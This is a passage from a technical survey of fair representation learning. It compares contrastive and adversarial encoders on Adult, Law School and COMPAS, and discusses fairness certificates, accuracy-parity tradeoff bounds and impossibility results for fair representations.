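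The researchers ran similar tests on Adult with age as the protected attribute instead of race or gender. They varied the size of the protected group by changing its age range. The next table gives the average of the differences in true and false positive rates, in points. In the last column, the protected group was people under 30, who were 6% of the high earners and 36% of the low earners.

| Protected group's share | 50% | 10% | 1% | Correlated with income |
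|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 4 | 5 | 13 | 23 |
| LAFTR for equalized odds | 4 | 6 | 16 | 18 |
| Conditional alignment, ordinary label loss | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Conditional alignment, balanced label loss | 2 | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| FFVAE | 5 | 8 | 13 | 19 |

Conditional alignment with an ordinary label loss had the smallest gap, or tied for it, in three of the four settings, and its advantage was clearest when age was correlated with income. The results for the 1% group, people aged 71 to 74, are much less certain because the balanced test set had only 208 people, so each true positive rate depended on 52 of them. The 10% group was people aged 32 to 35, so the columns differ in the group's age as well as its share.

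The way the benchmark's results were reported also favors the methods. For each measure, the researchers reported the best test result over all fairness weights, averaged over three runs. A method's best accuracy and smallest gap may therefore come from different models, and the smallest gaps in the table may not be achievable at an acceptable accuracy.

Many of the fairer encoders still carried information about the protected attribute, sometimes more than the ordinary networks did. On Adult, a classifier could recover the age group from the supposedly neutral part of FFVAE's representation with at least 92% accuracy, compared with about 50% to 60% for LAFTR. Reddy and colleagues suspect that the methods reduce gaps mainly by balancing the groups in their losses rather than by removing group information. If so, much of the benefit of an adversary may come from a form of reweighting, and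 a fair test would compare an encoder trained with an adversary to an ordinary encoder trained with the same group weights.

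## Contrastive learning within subgroups

Contrastive learning trains an encoder by comparing people with one another. The fair versions are meant to control what the encoder learns about race and gender by changing which people are compared. Most versions need no labels at this stage. The main results date from 2021 to 2023, with another test from 2025.

### Learning from noisy copies

The person in the first example is 38, has 13 years of schooling and works 45 hours a week. The software rescales every column to a standard deviation of 1, makes two copies of the row and adds random noise to each, so one copy might have an age of 35 and the other 42. The two copies form a positive pair. One of them is the anchor, and copies of other people's rows are the negatives. The encoder is trained to give the anchor and its positive similar vectors, and to move the negatives' vectors away from the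 anchor's.

The usual loss is InfoNCE. For an anchor z, a positive z⁺ and negatives z₁, z₂ and so on, it is

L = −log [ exp(f(z, z⁺)) / (exp(f(z, z⁺)) + Σⱼ exp(f(z, zⱼ))) ],

where f is the cosine similarity of two vectors (1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite directions) divided by a constant called the temperature. Suppose the anchor has a similarity of 0.9 to its positive and 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 to three negatives, and the temperature is 0.5. The values of f are then 1.8, 1.0, 0.2 and −0.6, and their exponentials are 6.05, 2.72, 1.22 and 0.55, which add up to 10.54. The loss is −log(6.05/10.54), or 0.56. If training lowers the similarity of the closest negative from 0.5 to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.40.

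Adding noise comes from work on images and suits tables less well. Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2025) point out in *FairContrast* that many columns hold categories, and a slightly noisy occupation has no meaning. An alternative is to replace some of a person's values with another person's. In *DualFair*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this with half of the columns in Adult. When they switched to noise, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.78 and the demographic parity gap stayed at 3 points.

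Ordinary contrastive learning encourages the encoder to record race and gender, because these help distinguish the positive from the negatives. Suppose a batch of 150 people contains 100 white men, 20 white women, 20 Black men and 10 Black women, a ratio of 10:2:2:1. If the encoder recorded nothing, all 150 would be equally likely candidates for each anchor's positive, and the loss would be log 150, or 5.0. If it recorded only race and gender, it could at best narrow the candidates to the anchor's own subgroup. This would leave 100 candidates for a white man, reducing the loss by 0.4, and 10 for a Black woman, reducing it by 2.7. Recording the subgroup therefore reduces the loss most for people in the rarest one.

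### Choosing negatives from the same group

Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning for Improving Fairness in Self-Supervised Learning*, removed the incentive to record group membership by drawing an anchor's negatives from the anchor's own group. If the anchor is a woman, so are all the negatives, and recording gender no longer helps to find the positive. The form of the loss is unchanged. They proved that training maximizes a lower bound on conditional mutual information, which is the information that two copies of an example share beyond what group membership reveals.

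The method stops rewarding the encoder for recording gender, but it doesn't penalize the encoder for doing so. On Adult, an encoder trained within each gender can still learn gender indirectly. Because only some men are husbands, recording "husband" helps to distinguish between men, and recording "wife" does the same for women. Together, these two values reveal the gender of almost every married person. Wang and colleagues argue that the representation's limited size will exclude group information that isn't rewarded. This argument is less reassuring for Adult, because the dataset has 14 columns and the encoder has layers of 100 units.

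In the first experiment on Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, each positive pair was a record and its own representation. Every method had to keep the mutual information between gender and the representation below 0.1. With ordinary InfoNCE, the demographic parity gap was 23 points and the AUC was 0.62. With negatives from the same gender, the gap was 6 points and the AUC was 0.69, slightly better than the strongest earlier method (7 points and 0.68). Ma and colleagues gave no spread between runs, so the small advantage over the earlier method means little. All of these encoders also lost a lot of information about income. Han and colleagues report that a logistic regression on the raw records reaches an AUC of 0.91.

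Ma and colleagues got better results in a 2022 workshop version, which used pairs of noisy copies. The table gives accuracy and the gaps in percentage points, by gender for Adult and by race for Law School and COMPAS.

| | Accuracy | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult** | | | | |
| Ordinary contrastive | 83.1% | 21.0 | 32.0 | 41.0 |
| Same-group negatives | 85.4% | 11.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
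| LAFTR (adversarial) | 84.0% | 16.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| **Law School** | | | | |
| Ordinary contrastive | 83.6% | 8.6 | 11.0 | 21.2 |
| Same-group negatives | 84.8% | 5.1 | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| **COMPAS** | | | | |
| Ordinary contrastive | 71.2% | 10.3 | 13.4 | 22.7 |
| Same-group negatives | 71.0% | 8.0 | 8.1 | 13.2 |

Drawing negatives from the same group reduced every gap, and on Adult it also raised accuracy. The adversarial method still had the smaller equalized odds gap on Adult, but it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The Law School figures are hard to interpret because the file has 36,022 records, although only 27,478 students in Wightman's study released theirs.

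The amount of noise also affects fairness. On Adult, accuracy was highest with noise of a quarter of a standard deviation and a temperature of 0.25. Noise above three quarters of a standard deviation gave the smallest gaps when the temperature was low, but the representations then predicted income poorly. A comparison of contrastive methods is therefore valid only if they use the same noise and temperature, or researchers tune both for each method.

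### When a subgroup supplies few negatives

Drawing negatives from the same subgroup makes the task too easy for the rarest subgroup. In the batch of 150, a white man has 99 possible negatives and a Black woman has nine. Once the encoder can tell the ten Black women apart, perhaps by age and occupation alone, their loss is close to zero and provides little training signal for learning anything else about them. With K candidates, the InfoNCE lower bound on shared information also cannot exceed log K, which is 2.3 nats for ten candidates and 4.6 for a hundred. The effect may be smaller in practice, because all subgroups share one encoder and the representations of Black women can benefit from features it learned by comparing white men.

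One remedy is to store representations from earlier batches in a queue and use them as extra negatives. This supplies more negatives per step, but they still come from the same few people.

The clearest evidence of the problem comes from drug research. Laboratories test drugs in batches, and each batch systematically shifts the measurements in ways unrelated to the drugs. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove these batch effects, so they treated each batch as a subgroup. They trained encoders to match each drug's chemical structure to the change it causes in a cell's gene activity, then tested how well the encoders identified which held-out drug had caused a given change. The ordinary contrastive method ranked the right drug first 6.0% of the time. Drawing negatives from the same batch, which supplied only a few hundred, lowered this to 1.9%. But when all the candidates came from the right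 drug's own batch, training with same-batch negatives did slightly better than the ordinary method, 12.8% against 12.2%.

An encoder trained within batches had thus learned to compare drugs within a batch but not across batches. The same weakness could matter for people, because a lender that uses a single cut-off compares Black women with white men, and an encoder trained only within subgroups is not trained to make that comparison.

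Tsai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel*, let an anchor borrow negatives from people with similar values of the attribute. If the attribute is age and the anchor is 80, for example, people aged 70 to 90 get the highest weights. Their method replaces the sum over negatives with

(b − 1) × Σⱼ wⱼ exp(f(z, zⱼ)),

where b is the batch size. The weights come from the matrix (K + λI)⁻¹K, in which K contains the similarity between every two people's attribute values, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The factor b − 1 makes the negatives count as much for an anchor with a rare value as for one with a common value.

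They tested the method on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each with a randomly colored background, and treated the color as the protected attribute. The kernel raised digit recognition accuracy from 84.1% with the ordinary loss to 86.4%. It also raised the error in predicting the color from the representation from 48.8 to 64.7, and a higher error means less leakage. But sorting the colors into ten clusters and drawing negatives from the same cluster did about as well, with an accuracy of 85.9% and an error of 64.9. Using more clusters generally removed more information about color, but using more than ten lowered accuracy, as one would expect if small clusters supply too few negatives.

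Unlike colors or ages, subgroups defined by race and gender have no natural neighbors. If the kernel treats two people as similar only when they share a subgroup, it gives everyone in the subgroup the same weight and everyone else zero, so the subgroup borrows no negatives from other subgroups. A researcher could instead count Black women as half similar to white women and to Black men. Black women would then have more negatives, but recording race in the representation would again help the encoder distinguish a Black woman's positive from negatives who are white women.

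### How InfoCORE weights the negatives

InfoCORE, the method that Wang and colleagues built for the drug data, keeps everyone as a possible negative but gives more weight to those who appear to come from the anchor's group. A classifier estimates this from the representation. If g is the anchor's subgroup, z₁ is the positive and z₂ to z_K are the negatives, the loss for an anchor z is

L = −log [ exp(f(z, z₁)) / ((1/K) Σᵢ wᵢ exp(f(z, zᵢ))) ], with wᵢ = α p(g | z) + (1 − α) p(g | zᵢ),

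where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to subgroup g. The software computes the loss with each member of a positive pair as the anchor and averages the two. It alternates between improving the encoder with the classifier fixed and improving the classifier with the encoder fixed.

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the weights differ. Suppose the anchor in the earlier example is a Black woman, the closest negative is another Black woman, and the other two negatives are white men. The classifier gives each of the women a 0.5 probability of being a Black woman and each of the men a 0.05 probability. Training pushes each negative away from the anchor in proportion to its term in the sum, and the table shows the share of the total push that falls on the other Black woman.

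| Loss | Share of the push |
|---|---|
| Ordinary InfoNCE | 61% |
| InfoCORE, α = 1 | 61% |
| InfoCORE, α = 0.5 | 74% |
| InfoCORE, α = 0 | 94% |
| Same-subgroup negatives only | 100% |

With α = 1, all the weights equal p(g | z), so they cancel out of the comparison between negatives, leaving the ordinary loss. Strictly, this is true only if training treats the weights as constants. Otherwise the loss contains an extra term, log p(g | z), which pushes the encoder to make the anchor's subgroup harder to recognize, much as adversarial training does. A separate setting controls the strength of this effect, and Wang and colleagues turned the effect off for the drug data.

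The weights also change during training. If the representation reveals everyone's subgroup and α is 0, the classifier gives people in the anchor's subgroup a probability near 1 and everyone else a probability near 0, so InfoCORE behaves like the method with same-subgroup negatives. If the representation reveals nothing about subgroup, the classifier can only give everyone the subgroup's overall share, such as one fifteenth, and the weights are equal. The encoder can then compare a Black woman with everyone in the batch, and it can't use race or gender to tell them apart because the representation no longer contains either.

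InfoCORE did well on the problem it was designed for. On the gene activity data, it ranked the right drug first 6.4% of the time among all held-out drugs and 14.0% within a batch, more often than both alternatives. In a simulation with five kinds of drug effect and 25 batches of 50 drugs, a classifier identified the effect from InfoCORE's representation of the cell's response 73% of the time, compared with 45% for same-batch negatives and 44% for the ordinary loss.

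### The fairness experiment

Wang and colleagues then tested the three methods on Adult, Law School and COMPAS, with race and gender in place of the laboratory batch. For the training data, they sampled white men, white women, Black men and Black women in the ratio 10:2:2:1, and they added noise to create the pairs. All three methods stored representations in queues, one for each subgroup. The researchers froze the encoder, trained a two-layer network as the probe, and averaged each gap over the six pairs of subgroups. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds, in percentages or percentage points. CLIP is their name for the ordinary contrastive loss, after an image and text model that uses it, and CCL is the method with same-subgroup negatives.

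| | Accuracy | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult** | | | | |
| CLIP | 85.1 ± 0.1 | 13.1 ± 0.4 | 15.2 ± 1.7 | 20.7 ± 1.8 |
| CCL | 85.1 ± 0.2 | 13.2 ± 1.1 | 13.3 ± 2.8 | 19.0 ± 3.3 |
| InfoCORE | 85.2 ± 0.1 | 12.4 ± 0.5 | 9.7 ± 0.8 | 14.9 ± 1.1 |
| **Law School** | | | | |
| CLIP | 83.1 ± 0.2 | 18.4 ± 0.9 | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 30.9 ± 1.4 |
| CCL | 83.0 ± 0.3 | 16.7 ± 0.9 | 6.7 ± 0.9 | 27.8 ± 1.5 |
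| InfoCORE | 82.7 ± 0.4 | 15.7 ± 1.8 | 6.0 ± 1.4 | 25.4 ± 3.6 |
| **COMPAS** | | | | |
| CLIP | 60.8 ± 2.3 | 9.5 ± 1.1 | 11.7 ± 1.9 | 18.4 ± 2.4 |
| CCL | 59.5 ± 2.3 | 8.9 ± 1.7 | 10.1 ± 3.0 | 17.1 ± 3.4 |
| InfoCORE | 60.1 ± 2.1 | 8.2 ± 0.8 | 9.3 ± 0.8 | 15.3 ± 2.5 |

InfoCORE had the smallest gap in all nine comparisons. Its gaps are smaller than those of the ordinary loss by about two standard errors or more in every case, where the standard error is the standard deviation over the five seeds divided by √5. Its advantage over CCL exceeds two standard errors only for equal opportunity and equalized odds on Adult, and the differences on Law School and COMPAS are all small enough to be chance. These standard errors cover only the variation between seeds, and the small subgroups in the test data add further uncertainty.

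Subtracting the equal opportunity gap from the equalized odds gap gives the average difference in false positive rates. On Adult, this difference was 5.5 points with the ordinary loss and 5.2 with InfoCORE, so almost all of the gain came from true positive rates. InfoCORE evidently helped the probe recognize high earners at more similar rates across subgroups. On Law School, the false positive rates differed by 23 points with the ordinary loss and 19 with InfoCORE. Most of the remaining unfairness there comes from differences across subgroups in how often the probe wrongly predicts that students who failed the bar exam passed it.

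The accuracy figures are easier to judge against a baseline that predicts the more common label for everyone. On Adult, this baseline would be right about 75% of the time, so all three encoders kept a good deal of information about income. The Law School file was probably the one with 27,479 records, because Wang and colleagues followed the data split of *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, which uses it. The baseline is right 80% of the time on that file, so the encoders' advantage was only about three points, and InfoCORE lost 0.4 of those points compared with the ordinary loss. On COMPAS, predicting no new arrest for everyone would be right about 53% to 55% of the time, and the probes were right about 60% of the time. Small gaps are easier to achieve with a probe that has learned little, so the COMPAS results are the least impressive of the three.

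The strongest result is on Adult, but the ratio 10:2:2:1 gives Black women a slightly larger share of that dataset than they naturally have. The experiment therefore doesn't show that InfoCORE helps most when a subgroup is unusually scarce. Wang and colleagues attribute CCL's weaker results to how few people are in the minority subgroups. This explanation fits the drug results. It may also help explain why same-group negatives reduced the equalized odds gap on Adult from 41 to 7 points in the workshop paper but only from 20.7 to 19.0 here. But the two experiments also differ in the number of groups, the probe and the training method, so scarcity is only one possible cause.

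If CCL performs worse because it lacks negatives, InfoCORE's advantage should grow as the under-sampled subgroup shrinks and disappear when all four subgroups are the same size. One could test this directly by training both methods at several ratios with the same total number of rows, but Wang and colleagues tried only one ratio. They also didn't specify whether the rows used to train the probe were under-sampled, so part of each gap may come from the probe.

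The experiment also compared only three methods, all of them contrastive. It included no adversary, no penalty on mutual information and no reweighting baseline. An ordinary encoder trained with subgroup weights would have been an especially useful comparison, since InfoCORE also works by changing weights. The paper gives α for the drug experiments (0.33 for gene activity and 0.83 for cell images) but not for the fairness experiment, which makes the result harder to reproduce. The evidence suggests that, at this ratio, InfoCORE is a better choice than the ordinary contrastive loss on all three datasets and probably better than CCL on Adult.

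### Changing the positive pairs

Later methods change which records count as a positive pair, to try to keep gender from entering the representations through columns such as "husband". DualFair trains a generator to rewrite each record as if the person had a different gender, including related columns, so a husband may become a wife. The original and rewritten records form a positive pair, and training on these pairs pushes the encoder toward similar representations for husbands and wives. DualFair makes the representations of each group follow the same bell-shaped distribution instead of pushing individual negatives away.

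Han and colleagues compared DualFair with the 2021 version of same-group negatives and with LAFTR, the adversarial method, on all three datasets. They used gender as the protected attribute and didn't under-sample any group. The table gives the overall AUC, followed by the demographic parity gap in points.

| | Adult | Law School | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on raw records | 0.906, 19.3 | 0.852, 4.6 | 0.735, 11.8 |
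| LAFTR | 0.894, 17.3 | 0.638, 7.3 | 0.714, 4.9 |
| Same-group negatives | 0.825, 8.8 | 0.798, 7.4 | 0.719, 5.0 |
| DualFair | 0.800, 2.9 | 0.779, 5.3 | 0.724, 4.0 |

On COMPAS, DualFair had both a higher AUC and a smaller gap than the other two fair encoders. On Adult, it nearly closed the gap but lost more than 0.1 of AUC, while LAFTR kept most of the AUC but left most of the gap. A single setting for each method can't show which offers the better trade-off between accuracy and fairness. On Law School, the raw records gave the smallest gap, probably because gender has so little to do with passing the bar that the encoders had almost nothing to remove.

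Matching the distributions seems to matter more than the rewritten records for parity between groups. Without either, DualFair's gap on Adult was 12 points. Matching the distributions alone reduced it to 4, and adding the rewritten records reduced it to 3. The rewritten records mainly made the prediction for a person more similar to the prediction for that person's rewritten version.

*FairContrast*, the 2025 method, uses labels to pair each high-earning man with a random high-earning woman, and everyone else with a person of the same gender and income class. On Adult, Tayebi and colleagues report an accuracy of 84.4% and a demographic parity gap of 2.6 points, compared with 84.5% and 18.6 points for an ordinary network. The accuracies are averages over five runs, and the gaps are the largest of the five. A version whose contrastive loss ignores labels when choosing negatives had the same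 accuracy and a gap of 12 points.

The demographic parity gap of 2.6 points is small, but it implies that the model predicts a high income more readily for women than for men with the same true label. Suppose the model correctly identifies 60% of high earners. An accuracy of 84.4% then implies a false positive rate of about 8%. If both rates were equal for men and women, the gap would be about 10 points, because the share of high earners is 20 points higher among men. Tayebi and colleagues designed the pairs to bring high-earning men and women together, in the spirit of equal opportunity, but they report only demographic parity.

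Their theoretical argument also contains a sign error. They derive that the information shared by a positive pair is

I(Z; Y) + (1 − π) × I(Z; S | Y),

where I is mutual information, Z is the representation, Y the label, S the gender and π the share of pairs that join a man and a woman. Training maximizes this sum, so pairs within a gender reward the encoder for recording gender. The paper's theorem replaces the plus with a minus and treats the second term as a penalty. On the correct reading, pairing men with women only weakens the reward.

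*FairContrast* has not been tested on Law School or COMPAS, or with four subgroups. Under-sampling would affect it differently from methods that use same-subgroup negatives. At a ratio of 10:2:2:1 on Adult, it would have to use each high-earning Black woman's record as the positive for dozens of high-earning white men, which carries the same risk as giving that record a very large weight in an adversary's loss.

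## What a fair representation can guarantee

The experiments so far measure gaps only for probes that researchers chose. A data company that sells representations needs a guarantee that covers every classifier its customers might build, including one built to discriminate. It can guarantee a limit on the demographic parity gap, but only for the population it has studied, and the guarantee weakens quickly as subgroups get smaller. Most of the theory dates from 2019 to 2022, and its proofs still hold, but newer methods may do better than the ones in the experiments.

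### Why low leakage limits every later gap

An adversary that guesses people's groups by copying a probe's decisions gets a LAFTR score equal to the probe's demographic parity gap. That score also equals 2 × BA − 1, where BA is the adversary's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies in the two groups.

The best possible adversary does at least as well as any such copy, so for every classifier

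gap ≤ 2 × BA* − 1,

where BA* is the best adversary's balanced accuracy. If nobody can guess the group with a balanced accuracy above 55%, no classifier trained on the representation can have a gap above 10 points. The limit can't be any lower, because a customer could use the best adversary itself as the classifier. For equal opportunity, the same reasoning applies to people with a positive label.

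The bound requires the best possible adversary, but training provides only the best one that a particular small network found. A customer with a stronger model may recover more information about the sensitive attributes, as Chouldechova and Roth warned in 2018.

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) showed how large the difference can be in *Fair Normalizing Flows*. They trained three adversarial encoders on Adult with sex as the protected attribute, then attacked the finished representations. LAFTR was trained against an adversary with one hidden layer of 8 units, and the attack used three layers of 200. For the other two methods, a simple preprocessing step was enough. The table gives the balanced accuracy in recovering sex and the gap a customer could produce by making decisions with the stronger classifier.

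| Encoder | Adversary of the kind used in training | Stronger classifier | Achievable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | 72% | 85% | 69 points |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50% | 85% | 70 points |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 67% | 75% | 49 points |

MaxEnt-ARL scored 50% on its own test, which looked perfect because guessing would give the same result. But a customer could have used its output to build a classifier that flagged men and women at rates 70 percentage points apart. A leakage figure is therefore only a lower limit on what someone could recover, and it is of little use unless the researcher also tried stronger classifiers of several kinds.

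### Certificates

A certificate is an upper limit on the gap between groups, and it holds for every classifier later trained on the representation. To compute one, a company has to know how the best adversary would behave. This is impractical for an ordinary neural encoder because many different records can produce the same vector.

Balunović and colleagues solved this with a separate reversible encoder for each group. Given an estimate of how common each kind of record is in each group, they can calculate how common each vector will be in each group. The best adversary then picks the group in which a vector is more common. On Adult, they calculated an upper limit of 61% on any adversary's balanced accuracy, and the attack reached 60%. Income accuracy was 84.4%, compared with about 86% for the adversarial encoders. However, the limit holds only for the estimated frequencies, and usually nobody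 knows how far those are from the true ones.

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) restricts the encoder to avoid estimating frequencies over all possible records. A decision tree sorts people into a limited number of cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same vector. The splits are selected to put people with similar labels together while mixing groups. The best adversary can then make only one guess about group for each cell.

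| Cell | Men | Women | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 400 | Man |
| 2 | 300 | 300 | Either |
| 3 | 200 | 300 | Woman |

If the adversary guesses "man" in cell 2, it correctly classifies 80% of the men and 30% of the women. Its balanced accuracy is 55%, so no classifier can have a gap above 10 points in this sample.

FARE extends the limit to the whole population by allowing for sampling error in three steps. It cautiously estimates each group's overall share, then each group's share of every cell, and finally the average over the cells. Each step uses separate data, and together they have at most a 5% chance of giving a limit that is too low. The method requires no assumptions about the shape of the data or the customer's model.

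Jovanović and colleagues tested a certificate on medical records, with age above or below 60 as the protected attribute. The first classifier they trained had a gap of 26 points, and the certified maximum was 39. They then trained 24 more classifiers of various kinds on the same representation, making half of them as unfair as possible. All 24 had gaps below 39 points. Some of those trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the first classifier, so testing only the first would have underestimated the risk even from well-meaning customers.

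Restricting the encoder lowers accuracy somewhat. On the Folktables income task, FARE's best accuracy was up to 1.5 points below that of a model trained on the raw data. The certificates can also be too loose to be useful. When the researchers reused representations to predict other medical conditions, one had a measured gap of at most 20 points but a certified upper bound of 73 points.

### Why certificates loosen for small subgroups

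FARE's certificates were tighter with more data and usually looser with more cells. In one series of runs, raising the maximum number of cells from 3 to 50 increased accuracy from 78.6% to 81.2% and reduced the measured gap from 8 points to 6. However, the certificate rose from 14 points to 30 because each cell held fewer people.

A rare group has a much larger effect on the certificate. Suppose a company trains on 10,000 people and uses 2,000 more for each of the two later steps, and the cells contain the same shares of men and women as in the example. FARE's certificate is about 24 points if half of the people are women, but about 74 points if only 5% are. The encoder is equally fair in both cases, with a true limit of 10 points. The certificate rises because only 100 women are counted in the cells, and because FARE divides their estimated share of each cell by their small share of the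 population, which magnifies any uncertainty.

Part of this comes from FARE's particular formulas. Balunović and colleagues estimate the adversary's success separately within each group. Adapted to groups of different sizes, their formula adds a margin of about

√(2.2/n₀) + √(2.2/n₁)

at 95% confidence, where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups. With 1,900 men and 100 women, the margin is 18 points. This version needs the best adversary in advance, which FARE does not. But its margin also grows as a group shrinks, and cutting a subgroup to a quarter of its size doubles that subgroup's part of it.

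The Adult test set contains about 9,000 white men and 695 Black women, so a parity certificate for this pair needs a margin of 7 points. Equal opportunity compares only the high earners in each group, about 2,900 white men and 42 Black women, so the margin rises to 26 points.

With four subgroups, a company has to certify all six pairs and allow a smaller chance of error for each. The pair with the widest margin is Black men and Black women, with 136 and 42 high earners and a margin of about 42 points. Even if the measured leakage were zero, the company could not use this method to promise an equal opportunity gap below about 42 points.

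Jovanović and colleagues report that FARE is robust to imbalance, but they tested a milder problem than under-sampled race and gender subgroups. They drew training sets of 49,053 Californians in which up to 90% were of one sex, and the results barely changed. Even at 90%, the smaller group had about 4,900 members, more than twice the number of Black women in all of Adult.

### What parity costs when base rates differ

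When base rates differ between groups, a model that satisfies exact parity must make some errors, even if it could otherwise predict perfectly. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated the minimum error, including for cases where parity is only approximate.

Let p be a group's base rate, r the share of the group that a classifier flags, and e its error rate in that group. A single wrong prediction changes the number of people flagged by one, so r can differ from p by at most e. To get from one group's base rate to the other's, one can go through the two flag rates:

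|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − r₀| + |r₀ − r₁| + |r₁ − p₁| ≤ e₀ + gap + e₁.

Rearranging gives

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − gap.

On Adult, the base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. With a parity gap of zero, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 19.7 points, so at least one of them is 9.85 points or more. With a gap of 10 points, the minimum sum is 9.7 points.

The bound limits the sum of the two groups' error rates but doesn't determine how the errors are divided between them. If predictions start out perfect, flagging 31% of both sexes achieves parity with the fewest errors. Predictions for men stay perfect, but those for 19.7% of women are wrong. Overall error is only 6.4% because women are a third of the data. Flagging 11.3% of both sexes would shift the 19.7% error rate to men and raise overall error to 13.3%. Minimizing average error therefore favors the larger group here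 too.

Zhao and Gordon also trained networks on Adult with an adversary of increasing weight. The last column applies their bound to each measured gap.

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Men's error plus women's | Parity gap | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

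The measured sums are far above the minimum, since no model predicts income perfectly from these columns. Removing most of the gap lowered overall accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and reduced the gap by only 0.4. The theorem proves that parity rules out a perfect model, but it is a poor guide to how much accuracy an ordinary model loses under parity.

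With four subgroups, the bound applies to every pair. In Adult, the base rates of white men and Black women differ by about 26 points, so under exact parity their error rates add up to at least that much. White men are more than half of the data, so flagging every subgroup at the white men's base rate again gives the lowest overall error. White men would then have an error rate of zero, Black men 13%, white women 20% and Black women 26%. The overall error would be 7.5%, and Black women's errors would contribute only 1.3 points of that. The minimum sum of the two error rates is about 32 points for white and Black men in Law School, using results from the first attempt at the bar exam, and 12 points for Black and white defendants in COMPAS.

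The bound measures errors against the recorded label. Where police arrest one group more readily than another, that label can be wrong about who reoffended, so some of the errors that parity forces may be correct predictions.

### New populations and new tasks

All these guarantees apply to the population that supplied the data. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that none of them can hold for every population. If a classifier flags someone in one group and passes over someone in the other, a population could consist entirely of people like these two, and its parity gap would be 100 points. Only a representation that gives everyone the same vector avoids this.

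Real changes are less extreme but work the same way. Suppose an encoder puts half of white men and half of Black women in cell 1, so a lender that approves everyone in cell 1 approves both groups at the same rate. If a new branch attracts Black women, 80% of whom fall into cell 1, the approval rates differ by 30 percentage points, although neither the encoder nor the lender's rule has changed.

Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dataset of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. The example is less convincing than the proof because demographic parity compares rates within groups, so changing the groups' relative sizes doesn't change the gap if each group still contains the same kinds of people.

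Under-sampling Black women at random makes them scarcer without changing what they are like, so for a fixed encoder and classifier, the true gaps between the four subgroups stay the same. The gap between women and men can change, because each of those groups is a mixture of racial subgroups. The next table shows a hypothetical classifier that has parity by gender at the ratio 10:2:2:1, applied to people of whom half are Black.

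| | White | Black | Flagged at 10:2:2:1 | Flagged if half are Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 34% | 10% | 30% | 22% |
| Women | 35% | 20% | 30% | 27.5% |

A certificate for gender alone would hold for the first mix but not the second. Equal rates in all four subgroups would protect against any change in the mix, but not against a change in the people within a subgroup. Some changes are small in practice. FARE's results got somewhat worse when it was trained on Californians surveyed in 2015 and tested on those surveyed in 2016. Ding and colleagues found larger differences between states than between years.

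A parity certificate does not depend on the label, so it covers any new prediction about the same population. Equalized odds does depend on the label, which makes it hard to guarantee for two different tasks at once. Lechner and colleagues proved that if a representation allows perfect predictions for both tasks, and every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for both, then base rates must be equal across groups in each task.

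To see why, take income and loan repayment. A customer could use the perfect income predictor to predict repayment. Equalized odds then requires both groups to have the same share of high earners among repayers, and the same share among defaulters. If the customer instead uses the repayment predictor to predict income, both groups must have the same share of repayers among high earners, and the same share among low earners. Together, these shares determine the proportion of each group in each of the four combinations of income and repayment, so the two groups must have identical proportions and therefore identical base rates. The theorem assumes perfect accuracy and protection against every classifier, so it does not rule out approximate fairness on similar tasks.

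The paper also warns anyone who sells representations that two features can each be harmless alone but reveal a sensitive attribute together. Suppose the encoder outputs a random 0 or 1 for each person, and the lender already holds a second digit that matches the first for men and differs for women. Neither digit alone contains any information about gender, but comparing them identifies it every time. A certificate covers customers who use the representation alone, and lenders usually have other data about their applicants.

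### The case against using the method where accuracy matters

Jones and colleagues (ICLR 2025) consider settings such as medical diagnosis, where closing a gap between groups by making predictions worse is unacceptable. They divide the input into features caused by the condition to be predicted and features caused by the protected attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the first might be the lesion and the second the color of the surrounding skin. They call data unbiased if the second kind of feature adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the first.

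An ordinary model trained on enough unbiased data does not use skin color, so a fair encoder has nothing to remove. If the training data are biased, the ordinary model uses skin color and the fair encoder prevents it. But if the people scored later come from the same biased distribution, skin color still helps predict the recorded label, so removing it makes predictions worse. The encoder can improve predictions only if the training data have a bias that later data lack. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) repeats the argument for image analysis.

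The researchers distinguish three sources of bias. Groups may differ in how common a disease is (prevalence), how it looks (presentation) or how doctors label it (annotation). To test each one, they altered half of the positive cases in one group in five collections of medical images, either removing the images, blurring them or relabeling them as healthy. They trained ordinary and fair models on every version, 660 runs in all, and tested them on unaltered images.

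Without any added bias, the fair encoder was not clearly better for either group in any of the 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. With added bias, it helped only when the images of one group had been blurred to represent a difference in presentation. It then raised accuracy for that group, but only where a model could easily tell the groups apart. With removed or relabeled cases it gave little benefit, and where the groups were hard to tell apart it substantially lowered accuracy for both, probably because group information in such images is entangled with signs of the disease.

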